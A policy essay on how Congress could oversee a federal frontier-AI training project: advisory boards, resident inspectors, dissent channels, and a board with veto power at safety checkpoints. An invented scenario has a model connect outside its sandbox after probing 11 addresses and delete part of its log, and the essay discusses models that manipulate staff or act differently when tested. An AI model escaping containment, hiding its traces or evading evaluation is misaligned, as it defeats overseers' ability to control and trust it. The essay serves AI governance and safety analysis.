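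An advisory board is easier to pass into law because it does not threaten anyone's schedule. The DNFSB's record suggests that the law should explicitly give the board access to drafts and require the developer to cooperate with its staff even if every seat is empty. Access to drafts matters because advice on a training plan is most useful before the plan is final. The computers that run the tests could copy the results to the board automatically, so that no one would have to approve a request.

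A board like this could tell Congress and the public about a danger the developer wanted to keep quiet. It would still fail in the most important case, when the developer has read the warning and wants to continue. Publicity has time to work when a reactor takes years to build, but it may come too late for a large training run, which can finish in less than three weeks.

### Inspectors from another agency

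Resident inspectors see problems as they happen, and inspectors who belong to another agency do not depend on the project's managers for promotion. The inspectors need security clearances, which British inspectors at nuclear warhead factories have obtained.

Several plans for private developers use this idea. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A machine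 like Solstice could finish about 30 large runs in that time.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a congressional plan, would also place resident examiners "at companies", with full access to facilities and models. The idea comes from bank supervision, nuclear plants and the Pentagon agency that stations staff in weapons factories. The plan contains no provision for models that the government trains itself. A company training a model for DOE would presumably get examiners, and Argonne might too, because the contractor that runs the laboratory is legally a company, but a defence agency that trained a model with its own staff would not.

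The plan's separate section on military AI, which might cover such an agency's model, calls for documented risk assessments and independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. These checks come before deployment, though, so they would not catch a danger during training. Under the plan, DOE's laboratories would also help write the hazard levels that determine how strong a model's safeguards must be. Their knowledge of nuclear weapons would be useful, but a laboratory training its own model would be helping to set the standard for that model.

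The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants government examiners to check companies first, with private verifiers helping only once their market can resist capture by the industry. On a state project, however, a government examiner might be as reluctant to embarrass the government as a private verifier is to lose a client. Congress could reduce this risk by using both examiners from an agency that has no stake in the model and private specialists whose contracts the developer cannot cancel.

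Inspectors who live on site make friends with the people they inspect, which can make them lenient. The NRC moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years, but two years would be more sensible for AI. If two agencies inspected each other's models, as happens with American pathogen laboratories, each would also have a reason to go easy on the other.

### Audit and dissent inside the project

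Engineers usually learn about a danger before inspectors do. An Atomic Energy Commission adviser complained to superiors about General Electric's "fake probabilities" and then waited years for the issue to be resolved, so a good internal process has to resolve complaints promptly as well as collect them.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes between channels that report a disagreement and channels that resolve it. Leaders can read a report and do nothing. Under the NRC's process for differing professional opinions, a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case, and the complainant can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a surrogate to argue the case so that the complainant can stay anonymous.

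American whistleblower law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. This standard is hard to meet for AI because experts disagree about how likely the worst dangers are. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether those rules worked. DOE and the Defense Department already have inspectors general, but few of their staff know much about AI safety. Congress could create a special inspector general for the project, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The auditors would then have more expertise and a single subject, though a president could still fire the inspector general. Although an internal process is the best way to find problems, it is among the weakest ways to make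 leaders act on them.

### Reports to Congress

Congress can demand a report before a training run starts and another after any serious incident. It controls the project's funding, and the president cannot fire its members. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, which removes one common excuse for refusing them information.

A law on AI should require reports to several congressional committees, including at least one with no interest in promoting the project. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received all the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets, then used its position to press the agency to build reactors faster.

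Timing is a bigger difficulty, because inspectors general normally report to Congress twice a year, and a project could train and use several models between reports. Congress could instead forbid the project to spend money on a training run until, say, 30 days after it had sent its safety case to Congress. It could not give a committee the right to approve the run, because the Supreme Court ruled that kind of veto unconstitutional in 1983. To stop the run, Congress would have to pass a new law within the 30 days, probably over the president's opposition.

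### The same duties for public and private developers

The simplest reform would apply the same rules to government projects as to companies. A law could define a developer as any company, public body or contractor that trains a model above a given amount of computation, and waive the federal government's immunity from orders and fines. Congress did much the same for hazardous waste in 1992, and the EU's AI Act includes public authorities in its definition of a provider.

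American bills still tend to be written with companies in mind. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, counts a developer as large only if it has taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. So, as with the state laws, a new federal agency that sold nothing would not be covered. The text's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

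The bill would license private organisations to assess the biggest developers. These organisations would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, but not of the government. An organisation that depended on DOE contracts could meet this requirement and then assess a DOE model.

Holding public and private developers to the same legal duties would be a simple way to close the legal gaps between them. But US state laws on frontier AI do not let anyone stop a private training run, so a federal project under the same rules would face only reporting requirements, audits and fines.

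### A board with binding power

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these designs in a proposal that assumes the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every mental task, into one project under its control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether that would be wise. The proposal is based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Nobody has tried the whole arrangement.

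The proposal centres on a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give the board power to approve or forbid training a model at a new level of computation, and using a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Its members would have the same access as on-site contractors. They would judge only technical safety, leaving decisions about military use and diplomacy to others.

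Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee of 1945, which planned for the use of the atomic bomb and for nuclear energy after the war. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. The DNFSB is a closer model for choosing members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, no more than three may come from one party, and the law requires them to have expertise. The AI board would differ mainly in having veto power.

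The project would have to present a safety case to the board at four kinds of checkpoint:

1. before pretraining, when the plans are final;
2. after pretraining, before post-training begins;
3. before anyone uses the model for work inside the project;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. A simple majority would be enough for minor decisions that are easy to reverse, such as changing a reporting rule.

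Between checkpoints, technical staff would report on the model at regular intervals, whenever the computation used to train it grew by a set multiple, and whenever it showed a listed dangerous ability. AI companies have used multiples of two, four and six in their own safety policies. If a new model will take ten times as much computation as the last one, a multiple of two would require three reports during the run, while a multiple of six would require only one.

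Any staff member, however junior, could have the run paused. One designated colleague would carry out the request and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota, where any production worker can pull a cord to stop the line.

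A risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but would have no part in deciding how to respond. This goes further than a 1983 National Research Council report on chemical hazards, which recommended that officials distinguish clearly between measuring a risk and managing it but cautioned that putting the two jobs in separate offices could stop people talking to each other. The stricter separation seems right here, because a team that had to meet a launch date would be tempted to underestimate the risk.

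### One run with a disputed result

Suppose a federal project at Argonne trains a model on Solstice under these rules, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The people, votes and risk estimates below are invented. The board has five members, and a supermajority is four votes.

Nobody can test the model before it exists, so the first safety case relies on smaller models trained the same way and on the plans for security and for the sandbox that will isolate the model. The risk-monitoring team puts the chance of a serious loss of control before the next checkpoint at 1 in 2,000. This is below the board's limit of 1 in 1,000, and the board approves the run five votes to none. Pretraining takes about 17 days, and the second safety case also passes.

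In the second week of post-training, a junior engineer notices in a log that the model connected to a server outside its sandbox while working on a programming task. The engineer calls the colleague on duty, who stops the run within minutes. Within the hour, the engineer sends a short report to the audit and risk-monitoring teams.

The head of development has an innocent explanation. A technician had left a connection open, and the model had been told to find a missing file. The risk-monitoring team points out that the model tried 11 other addresses first, then deleted part of its record of doing so. The log is consistent with both accounts, and the team raises its estimate to 1 in 200.

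If the office that wanted the model were in charge, its director could accept the innocent explanation and restart the run that afternoon. Here the board decides instead. It votes three to two to resume, but resuming requires four votes, so the pause continues.

The developers close the connection, rebuild the sandbox and give the model 300 similar tasks. It does not try to get out once. This sounds reassuring, but if the model tried to escape on 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing no attempts in 300 would be:

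(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

The result is good evidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but much weaker evidence that it is below 0.1%. A model that works on a million tasks could still make thousands of attempts. A model that can tell when someone is testing it would pose a worse problem, because even 300,000 clean tests might reveal little about what it does the rest of the time.

One of the two objectors asks for another set of tests, disguised as ordinary work and written by people outside the development team. These tests also turn up no problems, and the board votes four to one to let post-training continue. At the third checkpoint, the board allows the project to use the model for materials research but not to write the project's own software. It later turns down a request for internet access.

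The board never learns for certain why the model left the sandbox. Under the rules, the developers have to persuade four people who have no deadline to meet, whereas in an ordinary project the engineer would have had to persuade the developers.

### Who appoints and removes the board

Under this proposal, the president chooses the members and may pick people who already favour the project. A limit of three members from any one party helps a little, because the president's party cannot reach four votes alone. But views about AI risk do not follow party lines very closely, so a president could find supportive experts in both parties.

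Hastings-Woodhouse's plan covers how board members would be appointed but not how they could be removed. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, this is its most serious weakness, because a board that can forbid a training run plainly exercises executive power, so the president could fire its members. In the example, the president could have fired the two objectors on the evening of the first vote.

If the law defined a supermajority as two-thirds of the members in office, the remaining three could restart the run with two votes. If it required four votes regardless of vacancies, the run could not restart until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Congress should therefore write the four-vote requirement into the law. This would also give the White House a reason to keep the seats filled, which it never had with the DNFSB.

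### A claimed emergency

A president who thought China was about to overtake the project might not wait for the Senate. The proposal sensibly lets the president order a pause alone, but Congress would also have to decide whether a president could order the project to continue without the board's consent.

If the law did not mention emergencies, government lawyers would probably look for the power in other laws. A president can declare a national emergency for a year at a time, which makes special powers available under many of them. Congress can end the emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto.

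An explicit ban would put the board in a much better position. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, partly because Congress had decided against giving presidents that power. The court acted unusually fast, but the case still took eight weeks from seizure to ruling, more than three times as long as the pretraining run at Argonne would have taken.

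The law may not pass without some kind of emergency clause. Exemptions from waste law last up to a year, but even a 30-day exemption would cover an entire pretraining run. It would be better to limit the exemption by stage rather than by time. The president could give Congress written reasons and then let the project continue to the next checkpoint, where it would again need the board's approval.

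### Whether the experts depend on the project

Hastings-Woodhouse expects a centralised project to draft many or even most of the AI companies' staff, which would leave few experts outside it. Suggested sources of members for the oversight board include CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre; DARPA, the military research agency; and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research. Some of these members' independence could be limited, because someone from DARPA might hope to return there and a non-profit might need the project's permission to study any frontier model.

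Rules on conflicts of interest would help. They could limit members of the oversight body to one long term, bar them from holding any other government post, and require them to wait several years after leaving before working for the project or its contractors.

The government could also control the board through security clearances. A member without one cannot read classified evidence, and revoking a clearance attracts less attention than firing someone. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should normally leave clearance decisions to the executive, unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. The law creating the board could make an exception, for example by letting a member who loses a clearance appeal to a judge and keep access during the appeal.

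The risk monitors and auditors are in a weaker position than the board because the proposal places them inside the project. If they used only the project's computers and the tests its developers had built, they would depend on the project much as the AEC's licensing staff depended on the promoters of reactors for safety research. The monitors and auditors should report to the board, which should also set their budget.

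### Delay

Supporters of a national project would object first to the time these reviews take. On Solstice, 100,000 idle chips would cost $7.2 million a day at $3 per chip per hour. If the reviews at the first three checkpoints took ten days each, they would add a month to a run whose pretraining takes 17 days.

Much of that cost is avoidable. Reviewers can read most of a safety case while the previous stage is still running, and the chips can do other work while the board decides. The law could also require the board to vote within ten days, as long as a missed deadline did not count as approval.

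A long pause is harder to defend to an impatient president. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that the board should refuse permission without one. Under a strict reading, the project might have to stop for years. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this and argues that the project must be ready to give up the race. Anyone who created a national project to win that race would find this hard to accept, and the board would probably lose its power at this point.

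A single project can adopt strict limits without the risk that a less careful American company will overtake it, but it would still have foreign rivals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the danger of losing control of AI as high under a US national project, the same rating they give to continued private development with light regulation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI, so they are not neutral. Still, the point about foreign rivals is strong, because an independent board can make a project more careful but has no influence over how fast another country goes.

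### Secrecy

Each additional person with access to a secret model might leak it or be recruited by a spy. A board with 50 staff would add little to this risk in a project that employed thousands. Inspectors would also look for poor security, so they might well prevent more leaks than they caused.

Secrecy is a better argument for limiting what the board publishes. It should not release a list of the bioweapons questions a model answered correctly. But it could publish the date and result of each vote, the number of pauses and whether the project had met its conditions, with a fuller account after a few years, because none of that would help anyone copy the model.

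### Scarce expertise

A board can be independent and still not understand the model well enough to judge it. Publishing research on machine learning is not enough preparation, since Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The available tests are also immature. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that even OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

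DOE could evaluate a state project using its computers, secret data and thousands of scientists, but it might have a conflict of interest. The Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would have DOE evaluate private models, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) notes that DOE would have 90 days to set up the programme. The bill would also have DOE recommend a permanent system of oversight, with nationalisation among the options, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. DOE would then be advising Congress on whether the government should take over the companies it was testing, and their work might move to DOE's own laboratories.

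A safer arrangement would be to lend DOE's experts to a separate overseer and pay that overseer's staff enough to compete with AI companies. The overseer would also need its own computers to repeat the developer's tests and design new ones. Reserving 5% of Solstice would provide 5,000 chips, worth about $130 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. That is nearly three times the most that the House voted to authorise for the whole DNFSB in 2026.
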